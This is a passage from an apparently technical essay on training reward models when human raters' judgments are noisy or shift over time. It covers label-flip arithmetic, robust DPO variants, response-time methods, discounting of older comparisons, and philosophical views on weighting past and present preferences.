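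More data can make up for some of the lost precision. If a fraction $e$ of judgments flip, it takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons to establish which answer in a close pair is preferred. That is 1.6 times as many for 10% flips and 6.3 times as many for 30%.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated training on very noisy labels. The researchers drew 300,000 labels once from a Bradley-Terry model and kept them fixed throughout training, as developers do with a snapshot of human judgments. Although 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless versions, the results still followed the same scaling trend, but a little less closely. The paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

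Models trained on real preference data also tolerate many random flips. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the formula implies. However, a model that was originally right on 65% of comparisons and kept 79% of that accuracy would be right on only 51%, barely better than guessing.

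A larger model lost less accuracy in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). After the researchers randomised 25% of its training labels, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, down from 84.3%. Some random labels will have matched the originals, so fewer than 25% were wrong.

### Flips that favour one answer

Suppose answer A is short and correct, while answer B is long and padded. Raters who read both carefully pick A 60% of the time. Towards the end of a shift, some raters hurry and pick the longer answer. If these hurried judgments make up 20% of the total, A wins 48% of the comparisons (0.8 × 0.6).

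Hurrying changed only 12% of the labels, but it turned A's lead of 0.41 in fitted reward into a lead of 0.08 for B. If 12% of the labels had flipped at random instead, A would still have won 57.6% of the choices and led by 0.31.

More comparisons collected under the same conditions would only make the wrong result look more certain. With 100 comparisons, a 52 to 48 lead for B could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 at the same rate, B would lead by 5,200 to 4,800, which is four standard errors from an even split.

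Strong preferences are harder to reverse. If careful raters pick A with probability $p$, the order reverses when the hurried share exceeds $1 - 1/(2p)$. That threshold is 17% when $p$ is 0.6 and 44% when $p$ is 0.9. A modest bias would therefore make the reward model misrank many close cases, though it would still get the obvious ones right.

### A change of preference during collection

Suppose every label accurately records what the rater preferred that day, but preferences change halfway through collection. Raters pick A 90% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second. If both halves contain the same number of comparisons, A wins 60% overall.

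| Period | Choice rate for A | Score gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 90% | 2.20 |
| Second half | 30% | −0.85 |
| Pooled | 60% | 0.41 |

The pooled figure matches neither period. The reward model ranks A first even though most raters preferred B by the time collection ended. The ranking also depends on when the developer collected the comparisons. If three quarters had come from the second period, A would have won 45% overall and the model would have ranked B first.

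The pooled gap of 0.41 also differs from the average of the two gaps, which is 0.68. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for raters who differ from each other, and the same arithmetic applies to periods that differ. A single Bradley-Terry fit to mixed preferences does not generally recover the average score gap, however much data the developer collects. Once nearly everyone picks A, an even stronger preference for A hardly raises A's share of the choices, so the fit gives strong preferences too little weight.

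The pooled fit can even rank two answers in the opposite order from the average. Suppose A led by 4 points when a third of the choices were made, and B led by 1.5 when the rest were made. A is ahead by 0.33 on average but wins only 45% of the choices, so the fitted gap puts B ahead by 0.20.

The distortion was small when Echenique and colleagues analysed real data from 98 people choosing between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They compared the feature weights from one pooled fit with the average of the weights fitted to each person. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when the weights have the same proportions, levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. Preferences that reverse halfway through data collection would distort the weights more.

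### The highest accuracy a model could reach

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the rater's chosen answer higher. Unstable raters limit the accuracy of even a perfect model.

Suppose raters' views are fixed and their sittings are independent. If a rater makes her usual choice on a comparison with probability $m$, no model can match her new labels more often than that. By the conversion formula, repeat agreement of 68% corresponds to an $m$ of 80%, so the model's accuracy can't exceed 80%. The model can still match a rater's labels more often than she matches herself, because it can predict her usual choice every time, while either of her own two answers may depart from it.

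The 80% figure assumes that every comparison is equally unstable. If stability varies, the limit is lower. At the extreme, a rater who is certain about 36% of the comparisons and guesses on the rest also has 68% repeat agreement, but the best possible accuracy for her is only 0.36 + 0.32, or 68%. In general, if repeat agreement is $a$,

$$a \;\le\; \text{highest possible accuracy} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sqrt{2a-1}\big)$$

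Locating the limit within this range takes several repeats of each comparison.

A model with imperfect accuracy may still know a rater's preferences well. If it correctly identifies her usual choice on a share $k$ of comparisons, and stability is the same on all of them, its measured accuracy is

$$(1-m) + (2m-1)\,k$$

This is the formula for even-handed flips, with $e = 1-m$. If $m$ is 0.8, two reward models that identify the usual choice 90% and 80% of the time have measured accuracies of 74% and 68%. Unstable test labels thus make good and mediocre reward models look more alike. They also account for some of the extra prediction error for unsteady raters in the kidney study.

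An estimated ceiling can be wrong too. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) warns that a ceiling can overfit label noise when researchers use the same labels to calculate it and to test the model. The paper splits each item's raters into two groups, one for each purpose. Its ceilings apply only to models that predict labels from the same inputs and the same population of raters. If a model scores clearly above the ceiling, the paper interprets this as a sign of a faulty estimate, leaked test labels or a mismatch between the two tests, not superhuman performance.

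### How close the memory study's model came

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares its reward model's accuracy with repeat agreement. The model is a logistic regression that predicts which answer the participant preferred from twelve features, including the answers' relative length, their headings and whether they assume too much about the user.

The model correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices in the 291 "much better" pairs. Always picking the answer written without memories would have been right 55.0% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was right 58.1% of the time when asked to predict the choice directly. The paper describes the model's 72.8% as approaching the 73.9% repeat agreement for such pairs.

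The model may have more room to improve than that comparison suggests, because 73.9% repeat agreement allows an accuracy of up to 85%, which is 12 points above the model's. If all the pairs were equally stable, the model would have identified the participant's usual choice in about 83% of them.

The 85% limit is very uncertain, because it is calculated from a repeat agreement rate whose confidence interval runs from 60% to 84%. Those two rates give limits of 72% and 91%. If the limit were 72%, the model would already have reached it. The model's accuracy also has a margin of error of about five points either way.

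The 85% limit assumes that a model correctly predicts each rater's usual choice, but the researchers also tested the model on people whose choices it had not learned from. If even the best possible prediction of a new rater's usual choice were wrong on one pair in ten, the limit would fall to 78%.

Another complication could raise the limit. The derivation treats the two sittings alike, but the researchers selected these pairs because participants strongly preferred one answer in the first sitting. A participant is probably less likely to rate an answer "much better" by accident than to rate it slightly better by accident. If so, the first choices would be more stable than the second, and a good model could predict them more often than the repeat test suggests.

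The model's accuracy was 88.8%, slightly above the supposed limit, on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident. This could happen if some pairs were much more stable than others, in which case the overall limit would be below 85%. It could also be chance, since that group had only about 73 pairs.

### Deliberately swapped labels

To test how much corruption a reward model can tolerate, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the training data from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations in which raters picked the more helpful or less harmful reply. Wu trained two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on the dataset's 160,800 pairs with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them swapped, and tested every trained model on the same 8,552 unswapped pairs.

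Wu measured the strength of the reward signal by the average margin by which the chosen answer's score exceeded the rejected one's. According to a curve fitted to the results, swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, while Gemma required 32.6%.

The flip formula largely predicts the smaller margin. In an exact Bradley-Terry fit, a gap of 2.20 halves when 19% of labels are flipped, and a very small gap halves at 25%. The scores shrink because the labels have become less predictable. Gemma's margin shrank less than it would have in an exact fit, perhaps because a single pass through the data left its scores some way from the best fit.

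Accuracy changed less. DeBERTa's fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance, a fall of 17.4 points, only at 50%, where the labels contain no information about preferences. Wu concludes that standard accuracy is virtually unchanged at the swap rates that halve the signal. This is fair at 10%, since few developers would notice a drop of 0.9 points. But a 4.5-point drop removes about a quarter of the model's lead over guessing, and a developer with a clean model for comparison could detect it.

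Many rankings changed even where accuracy dropped only slightly. With 10% of labels swapped, the model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the clean model. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The swaps may not have caused all of these changes, since retraining on clean labels from a different random starting point would probably reverse some pairs too.

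In practice, a developer's test labels would be as unreliable as the training labels. Suppose a model scores 63% on clean labels, about what DeBERTa achieved after 30% of its training labels were swapped. If 30% of the test labels were also swapped, the same model would appear to score 55%. The developer couldn't tell whether the low score came from the model, the test labels or the difficulty of the prompts.

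The clean condition already contained ordinary choice noise, since the HH-RLHF raters were presumably no steadier than others, and Wu's swaps added to it. So although 68% repeat agreement implies that 20% of labels would depart from a rater's usual choice, that noise can't be treated as equivalent to a 20% swap rate in this experiment.

Wu also used the corrupted models to choose the best of up to 64 chatbot answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with the clean model. The benefit of choosing shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. The clean model was an uncorrupted version of the same reward model, so the experiment measures how far the corrupted models departed from it, not how much people would have liked the answers.

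Every corrupted model gave its chosen answer a higher score when it had more answers to choose from, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. This would happen with any reward model, even one that assigned scores at random, because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of 8. So developers can't treat a rising reward as evidence that the answers are improving.

### Why random swaps are a mild test

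Wu's swaps were unrelated to the answers' content. A reward model can memorise a random error but can't use it to predict other choices, and across thousands of pairs these errors largely cancel out. But when many raters change their judgments in the same direction, the changed labels favour answers that share a feature, such as length or warmth. A reward model can learn this preference and apply it to answers no rater has seen.

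Which labels are swapped matters, as well as how many. In another condition, Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the highest margins or the 30% with the lowest. Swapping the low-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the high-margin pairs left it largely intact. After the low-margin swaps, DeBERTa ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the clean model, compared with 23% after the high-margin swaps and 20% after random ones.

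Wu notes that raters are least steady on close calls, so real instability may do more damage than random swaps suggest. But Wu reversed all the close calls, and an indifferent rater would reverse only about half of hers. Reversing them all turns weak evidence for one answer into consistent evidence for the other, which is closer to a shared change of preference than to choice noise.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random label flips with patterned ones that favoured shorter answers, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's dataset. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary DPO and of Dr.DPO, a variant designed to tolerate wrong labels.

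| Flip rate | DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr.DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

At a flip rate of 20%, random flips lowered DPO's accuracy by less than half a point, while flips by length lowered it by 9 points, to near chance. Random flips did little harm to Dr.DPO, but flips by length pushed its accuracy below 50% at rates of 20% and above, meaning it ranked the rejected answer above the chosen one more often than not. DPO's accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the flip rate rises, which suggests that individual results could be off by a few points. Even so, flips by length lowered accuracy more than random flips did at every rate and for both methods.

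These flips were artificial, and nobody has measured how strongly real changes in raters' preferences correlate with a feature such as length. In the four-week trial of warmer and cooler chatbots, participants' ratings of warmth moved in a consistent direction, which gives some reason to expect a pattern.

A shared bias is also harder for a developer to notice, because it affects the test labels too. In the example of the hurried raters, a reward model that ranks the padded answer first matches 52% of held-out labels from the same shifts, while one that ranks the correct answer first, as most careful readers do, matches 48%. A developer who keeps the model with the higher accuracy would therefore keep the biased one.

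Held-out labels also cannot reveal a change that happens after collection ends. Suppose 90% of raters preferred A when the developer collected the snapshot, but only 30% prefer it now. A model that ranks A first would still agree with 90% of the held-out choices from the snapshot, but with only 30% of the choices people would make today.

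## Training methods that allow for noise and change

The right way to adjust training for unstable judgments depends on why they are unstable. If raters' answers vary but their underlying views have not changed, old and new labels are equally useful, and training should average out the errors. If their views have changed, the old labels describe preferences that raters no longer hold and should count for less.

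### Repeated labels as probabilities

A simple remedy for choice noise is to show each comparison several times and train on the share of choices that each answer won. If A won a share $s$ of the showings and leads by $\Delta = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$, the loss for that pair is

$$-s\,\log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; (1-s)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

With three choices for A and one for B, $s$ is 0.75, so widening the gap eventually increases the loss, whereas with a single label it always reduces the loss.

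Storing the four choices as four separate triples gives the same average loss, so the gain comes entirely from the extra judgments. Judging new pairs would take the same effort and show the reward model a wider range of texts. Repeated judgments may be more useful in the test set. If a rater makes her usual choice 80% of the time and her answers are independent, the majority of five answers matches her usual choice 94% of the time.

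Repeats don't remove the effect of misclicks, which pull A's share towards 50% however often raters see the pair.

### Losses that model flipped labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has a known probability $e$ of being flipped by accident, whichever answer it favours. They change the loss to correct for these flips. The table compares their loss with the ordinary one and with label smoothing, an older technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain. Here $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$, and $\Delta$ is the score of the stored winner minus that of the stored loser. The last column is for a pair on which raters would pick A 90% of the time (a true score gap of 2.20) and 10% of labels are flipped.

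| Loss | Formula | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $\ell(\Delta)$ | 1.52 |
| Label smoothing | $(1-e)\,\ell(\Delta) + e\,\ell(-\Delta)$ | 1.13 |
| Robust loss | $\dfrac{(1-e)\,\ell(\Delta) - e\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2e}$ | 2.20 |

Label smoothing keeps the model from becoming too confident, but it shrinks a gap that flips have already made too small. The robust loss restores the gap by subtracting the votes expected from flips. When $e$ is 0.1, each stored label adds 1.125 votes to its winner and subtracts 0.125 votes from its loser. If A wins 82 of 100 stored labels, it gets 82 × 1.125 − 18 × 0.125 = 90 votes, and B gets 10.

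The subtraction works on average over many labels. On a pair with only one label, the robust loss falls without limit as the gap widens, so a large model that memorises individual pairs could become far too confident. The correction also can't recover the precision lost to flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that training needs about 25 times as many comparisons when 40% of labels are flipped.

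They tested the losses at that flip rate by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of the human rater. DPO scored 0.99 on clean labels and 0.88 on flipped ones. The robust loss raised the flipped-label score to 0.99, while label smoothing lowered it to 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model on the flipped labels, the final score was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss.

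This test suited the method because the researchers had removed pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, then flipped labels at the same rate on every remaining pair. Human raters are least consistent on close pairs like the ones removed.

Developers also can't estimate the flip rate directly from repeat agreement, because weak preferences lower it too. If raters pick A 80% of the time with no accidental flips and a developer sets $e$ to 0.2, the corrected share for A is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 100%, which turns a weak preference into certainty. Chowdhury and colleagues propose choosing $e$ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out labels.

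These corrections showed limits in later tests. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a public set of safety comparisons. Label smoothing and the robust loss slowed the decline in performance, but it still dropped noticeably at the higher flip rates. Dr.DPO was the best existing method, although it had coped badly with labels flipped according to length in the experiment by Cho, Kim and Kim.

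*CompassDPO* introduces a method that did better than Dr.DPO at every flip rate. The method weakens the parts of each update that conflict with the model's current ranking and limits the influence of extreme examples. This helps when the conflicting labels are mistakes. But if raters have changed their minds, their new labels will also conflict with the model's ranking, and weakening those updates would slow the model's adjustment to the new preference.

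### Response time as a sign of preference strength

The time a rater takes may help show how strong her preference is, because people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to explain choices and their timing together. Evidence about the two answers accumulates from moment to moment:

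$$E(\tau) = v\,\tau + B(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the time since the rater began deciding, $v$ is the difference in value between the answers, and $B(\tau)$ is random noise. The rater picks A if the total reaches $+a$ first, and B if it reaches $-a$ first. A large $v$ carries the total quickly to one threshold, but when $v$ is near zero, the total wanders for longer and may reach either.

The chance of picking A is $\sigma(2av)$, so the choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of $2av$. The average decision time is $a\tanh(av)/v$, or $a^2$ when the answers are equally good. With $a = 1$, the average choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) divided by the average time equals $v$.

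The last column of the table shows how many judgments of one pair a developer needs to reach the same precision when using response times as well as choices, compared with choices alone. It uses the variance formulas in Sawarni and colleagues' paper.

| Bradley-Terry gap | Chance of picking A | Average decision time (tie = 1) | Judgments needed when times are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 100% |
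| 1.10 | 75% | 0.91 | 82% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 | 30% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 3% |

Response times help most when preferences are strong, because nearly everyone picks the same option and the choices alone barely distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one. They help much less on close calls, where raters' judgments are least stable.

A developer usually has only one response time for each comparison and must estimate the average. Errors in that estimate could distort the reward, so Sawarni and colleagues fit the reward in two stages. They first make rough estimates of the reward and the expected response time, then fit the final reward with a loss that adjusts for the difference between each recorded time and the expected one. Small errors in the rough estimates have almost no effect on the result. Their experiments used synthetic data and preferences between images.

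Judgments of chatbot answers are harder to time than judgments of images because raters have to read the answers first. Researchers often treat the time needed to take in an image as constant, but reading time depends on the text. If two long answers take 40 seconds to read and three seconds to judge, most of the total is reading time.

Haste can also distort the estimated gap. Suppose a rater stops at half the usual amount of evidence, so $a$ is 0.5 while the developer assumes 1. Her choices become more random, so fitting the choices alone would give half the true gap. Her times also become much shorter, so dividing choices by times would give twice the true gap. Recording how quickly she normally works would help the developer tell haste from strong preference.

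The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues offers a rough check on the drift-diffusion model. Raters took longer on controversial pairs when they departed from their usual choice, which is compatible with the model. The basic version predicts equal average response times for both options only when the same rater judges the same pair. The study's comparison pooled different raters and pairs, and people with weak preferences should both take longer and depart from their usual choice more often.

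Echenique and colleagues extend the approach to anonymous raters with different preferences. They can estimate the average value difference even when each person makes only one choice, provided everyone uses the same evidence threshold. In their data on choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later, this method worked about as well as knowing the threshold in advance. It could also correct the distortion from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to choices pooled from different periods, but the result would still average old and new preferences. Standard preference datasets for language models also don't record the response times the method needs.

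In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) give a reward model a few example comparisons from a person so that it can infer that person's preferences without retraining. If the preferences change, a developer could supply recent examples. Sun, Xu and Wei prove that one simplified single-layer model can't always adapt correctly from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, and argue that adding response times solves the problem. In their setting, however, ordinary logistic regression would recover the preference weights from enough varied comparisons, so the proof doesn't show that choices contain too little information.

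### Discounting older comparisons

None of these methods gives a recent choice more weight than an old one. Son and colleagues do this in non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), using their time-dependent reward.

They number the periods of data collection and call the present step $T$. They want the reward $r(x,y,T)$, having chosen the latest preference as the target. No comparison comes from step $T$ itself, so they fit that reward to all the earlier ones and reduce the weight of each according to its age:

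$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+},T) - r(x_i,y_i^{-},T)\big)$$

A comparison from the most recent step has a weight of 1, one from the step before has a weight of $\gamma$, and so on. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the loss is almost the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The DPO version uses the same weights.

Son and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.95$ in several experiments. At that rate, a comparison loses half its weight in about 13.5 steps, which is about two weeks if a step is a day and three months if it is a week. With one comparison per step, the discounted data are never more precise than $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma) = 39$ equally weighted comparisons, however long collection lasts. With 100 comparisons in each of 100 steps, the 10,000 discounted comparisons are about as precise as 3,850 equally weighted ones.

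When the share of raters picking A fell from 90% to 30% halfway through collection, an ordinary fit still ranked A first. If each half lasts 50 steps, discounting older judgments by a factor of 0.95 per step puts A's share at 34%, close to the current 30%. But the discounted fit would still rank A first until about 22 steps after the change, compared with 67 for the ordinary fit, if both use the latest 100 steps.

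A smaller $\gamma$ responds faster but leaves less data. The paper's theory recommends

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{d\,T}}$$

where $d$ is the number of reward weights and $B_T$ is a limit on how far the true weights move in total. In the paper's synthetic test, eight weights changed gradually during the middle third of 100 steps. The formula gives about 0.94 for that change, and accuracy stayed above 80% for every value tested from 0.5 to 0.97. A developer with real raters wouldn't know $B_T$.

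To test NS-DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the researchers simulated drift in three datasets:

| How they simulated the change | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Accuracy above 60% with NS-DPO and about 55% with ordinary methods |
| One reward model supplied the early labels and a different one the later labels | NS-DPO stayed above 50% while DPO failed to learn the new preferences when most labels changed |
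| Labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | Gap of more than 10 points under gradual change |

The advantage reached up to 20 points when a large change happened close to the end of collection. In the survey test, adding the time step to the prompt and training with ordinary DPO made little difference, so the model didn't learn to favour recent opinions from the time step alone.

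No rater changed her mind in these experiments, and a switch from one reward model to another is much sharper than the changes researchers have measured in people. The last test also set $\gamma$ using the known date of the change, so that comparisons from before it had less than 1% of the newest comparison's weight. A developer would seldom know that date.

In a test without drift, NS-DPO was as accurate as ordinary DPO. The paper concludes that a developer who doesn't know whether preferences have changed can use NS-DPO without hurting performance. One dataset of 10,000 comparisons is weak evidence for this, because how much discounting reduces accuracy depends on how much data remains.

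### Forgetting only where predictions fail

Discounting by age reduces the weight of every old judgment, including those that still hold. A user who once wanted short answers may now want detailed ones but still care just as much about accuracy. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) is designed to forget only the preferences that have changed.

PEARL chooses which of several chatbot answers to show a user, sees her rating of that answer and updates a small reward model. It also keeps an uncertainty estimate $u = \sqrt{g^{\top}A^{-1}g}$, where the list of numbers $g$ describes the user and answer together, and the matrix $A$ records how much evidence PEARL has about each feature. In ordinary methods of this kind, more ratings can only reduce the uncertainty. If a rating misses the prediction by more than the user's recent average, PEARL raises it again:

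$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(\text{rating} - \text{prediction})^2\, g\,g^{\top}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the increase, which applies only to the combination of features in the surprising answer. PEARL then becomes more likely to try answers with those features, especially for users whose ratings it has predicted badly.

The researchers tested this on PRISM. After initial training, they reversed the ratings of half the users, so that the answer each of them had liked most became the lowest rated. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 after ten passes through the data.

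| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| The same method without restored uncertainty | 0.616 |
| Discounting all evidence by 0.1% per interaction | 0.614 |
| Always showing the answer with the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| Discounting all evidence by 1% per interaction | 0.581 |
| Showing answers at random | 0.542 |
| No learning after the initial training | 0.541 |

Discounting evidence by 1% per interaction did worse than not discounting it. Evidence then loses half its weight after 69 interactions, which is too fast when about 1,500 users take turns. When nobody's ratings changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and always choosing the highest prediction scored 0.684, so PEARL's extra exploration lowered its score very little.

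PEARL's advantage appeared only after many passes through the same interactions. After one pass it scored 0.544, barely above random choice, and real users won't rate the same answers ten times while a system learns about them. When preferences changed gradually, restoring uncertainty added only 0.2 points on a 100-point scale.

A surprising rating can also be choice noise. PRISM's raters sometimes gave the same answer two scores 35 points apart, and PEARL would treat such a gap as a possible change. Its test for surprise made little difference in the experiment, since raising the uncertainty after every rating, whether or not it was surprising, scored 0.637. The experiment used inverted ratings, which are an extreme kind of change, so it doesn't show how well PEARL could tell a real but modest shift from inconsistent rating.

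### When the diagnosis is wrong

The next table shows what happens when a developer chooses the wrong approach. It assumes that raters compare poems A and B once in each of 100 steps. In one case, raters always have a 60% chance of picking A. In the other, that chance drops from 90% to 30% halfway through, so B should rank first by the end.

| What happened | Equal weights | Discounting with $\gamma = 0.95$ |
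|---|---|---|
| Choice noise only | Expected share for A is 60%; wrong ranking about 2% of the time | Expected share for A is 60%; wrong ranking about 10% of the time |
| Preferences changed | Expected share for A is 60%; wrong ranking more than 99% of the time | Expected share for A is 34%; wrong ranking about 2% of the time |

Discounting older comparisons discards good data and makes chance errors about five times as likely if the variation was noise, but weighting all comparisons equally preserves an outdated view if preferences changed. More data at every step would fix the problem with discounting, but under equal weighting it would only reinforce the wrong answer. A developer with plenty of comparisons can therefore discount somewhat as a precaution, while one with few needs better evidence of change first.

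Even a large dataset may cover some subjects at only one point during collection. If all the prompts about tax came 50 steps before the end, discounting at 0.95 would give them 8% of the weight of the newest prompts, even if nobody's view of good tax advice had changed. Discounting also magnifies temporary problems late in collection. The last five of 100 steps would carry 23% of the total weight instead of 5%, so a week of hurried judgments then could do much more damage.

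### What to record and when to collect again

To choose between averaging and discounting, a developer needs the date and session of every judgment, a lasting identifier for each rater, the exact instructions, and the order of the answers. The data must also include some comparisons repeated within a session and again at longer intervals, to separate noise from change. Recording reading time and decision time separately would make response-time methods possible.

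When a reward model pools all raters, changes in individual raters' judgments aren't enough to justify discounting old labels. If switches in opposite directions cancel out, the old labels remain useful, though a model fitted to each person would still need updating. The developer should therefore also track the overall share of choices for each option in a fixed set of pairs, using the same raters where possible so that a change in the pool of raters isn't mistaken for a change in their judgments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% on one pair, a developer needs about 390 independent judgments in each period.

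Discounting can't replace new data. Suppose collection ended a year ago and each step is a week. Moving $T$ forward by 52 steps multiplies every weight by the same 0.07, so the same scores still minimise the loss. The method can favour the latest labels in a snapshot, but it can't account for anything that happened after collection ended.

Developers can track changes in raters' preferences by collecting new judgments periodically, and they need fewer new judgments if they give the old ones less weight. Suppose raters chose A over B in 90% of 1,000 old judgments but now choose A only 30% of the time. If all judgments count equally, it takes more than 2,000 new ones for the reward model to rank B first. If each old judgment counts for a tenth as much as a new one, just over 200 are enough.

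## Which moment's judgment should count

Discounting old comparisons helps only if the newest judgments are the right ones to follow. Suppose a rater compares the two goldfish poems many times in January and picks poem A, the one in neat couplets, 95% of the time. In June she compares them many times again and picks poem B 75% of the time. Her preference has changed, because choice noise can't explain a reversal across so many answers. In Bradley-Terry scores, A led by 2.94 in January and B led by 1.10 in June. A developer who wants a chatbot to write poems for her has to decide which preference it should follow.

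To predict her next choice, the developer should use her judgment from June. But training a chatbot on a score means acting on that score, and a good prediction of what someone will choose isn't always a good guide to what she should get. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The second request shows what she wants at that moment, but not whether the assistant should obey it.

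### The earlier view

The earlier view should count in cases like Alice's. She expected to be tempted and asked the assistant not to obey her when she was. If a person formed the earlier view before using the system, it also has the advantage that the system can't have caused it.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to doubt the authority of an earlier judgment. Someone may want for years to be a poet, whether or not the desire lasts, and then lose the desire completely. If past desires counted as much as present ones, he might have to write poetry to satisfy an ambition he no longer has, which most people would find absurd.

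A defender of the earlier view can reply that some past wishes carry extra weight because of something more, such as a promise or a sacrifice. Alice gave an explicit instruction about her future requests. The rater did nothing like that in January, so her old taste for couplets should have little influence on what a chatbot writes for her in June, unless the chatbot caused her taste to change.

### The later view

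The rater will read the poem in June, and by then she will probably have read more poetry than she had in January. Following her June judgment also respects her right to change her mind.

However, a developer who always follows the later view commits to accepting every change in a rater's preferences, including changes the chatbot caused. In the four-week trial of warm and cool chatbots, people grew to like the cooler versions more as they used them. If a chatbot writes only loose verse for five months and the rater comes to prefer it, her June choices partly reflect the chatbot's influence.

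The later view can also depend on the decision it is supposed to settle. Suppose the rater tires of whatever she reads most, so five months of couplets would make her prefer loose verse, and vice versa. The developer then can't give her the style she will later prefer, because she will end up wanting whichever one the chatbot didn't write. People can face the same problem in their own lives, as when someone knows that she would prefer single life if she married and married life if she stayed single. Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) is about what it is wise for a person to do when her preferences change.

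### An average of both

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parents often come to value parenthood above almost everything else. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, concludes that a person should make such decisions on behalf of a collection of past, present and future selves. The value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its value to each self:

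$$U(\text{outcome}) = \sum_k w_k\, U_k(\text{outcome}), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The person combines these values with her present beliefs about how likely each outcome is. Pettigrew argues in a blog post for Open for Debate, also called *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), that future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and that past selves deserve some if the present self owes them for their sacrifices. These duties don't determine the exact weights.

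Whether A or B ranks first for this rater depends on how her January and June judgments are weighted. If they count equally, A stays ahead by 0.92, even though she now picks B three times out of four. B ranks first only if January's weight is below 27%.

The philosopher Susanne Burri (2022) objects in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that the theory gives too little help in choosing the weights. She discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can sign an irreversible agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign, but he knows that when he retires he'll prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, partly because people may reasonably give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to their present one. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer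 charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should choose the portraits, although her later values may be morally better. Burri notes that Pettigrew could add a rule that favours better values, but then that rule, rather than the averaging, would determine the choice.

Weighting judgments by their closeness to the present is also awkward for a developer, who isn't one of the rater's selves. This weighting favours A in January and B in June, so the developer has to decide whether "present" means the date of collection, training or use.

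Averaging also requires a common scale for the two selves. Bradley-Terry scores don't provide one, because the gap between two scores depends on how consistently someone chooses as well as how much she cares. Suppose the rater was tired in June and would have picked B 90% of the time after a good night's sleep. Her tastes would be the same, but B would then rank first unless January's weight was above 43%. Averaging the raw scores gives more influence to the self who chose more carefully.

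The best reply on Pettigrew's behalf is that a developer can't avoid choosing weights. Pooling all the labels gives each period a weight proportional to the number of comparisons it happens to contain, and discounting older labels gives each period a weight based on its age. An explicit average at least makes the choice visible. Burri herself recommends the book because she doubts that any work in decision theory could give much more practical guidance.

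### The view on reflection

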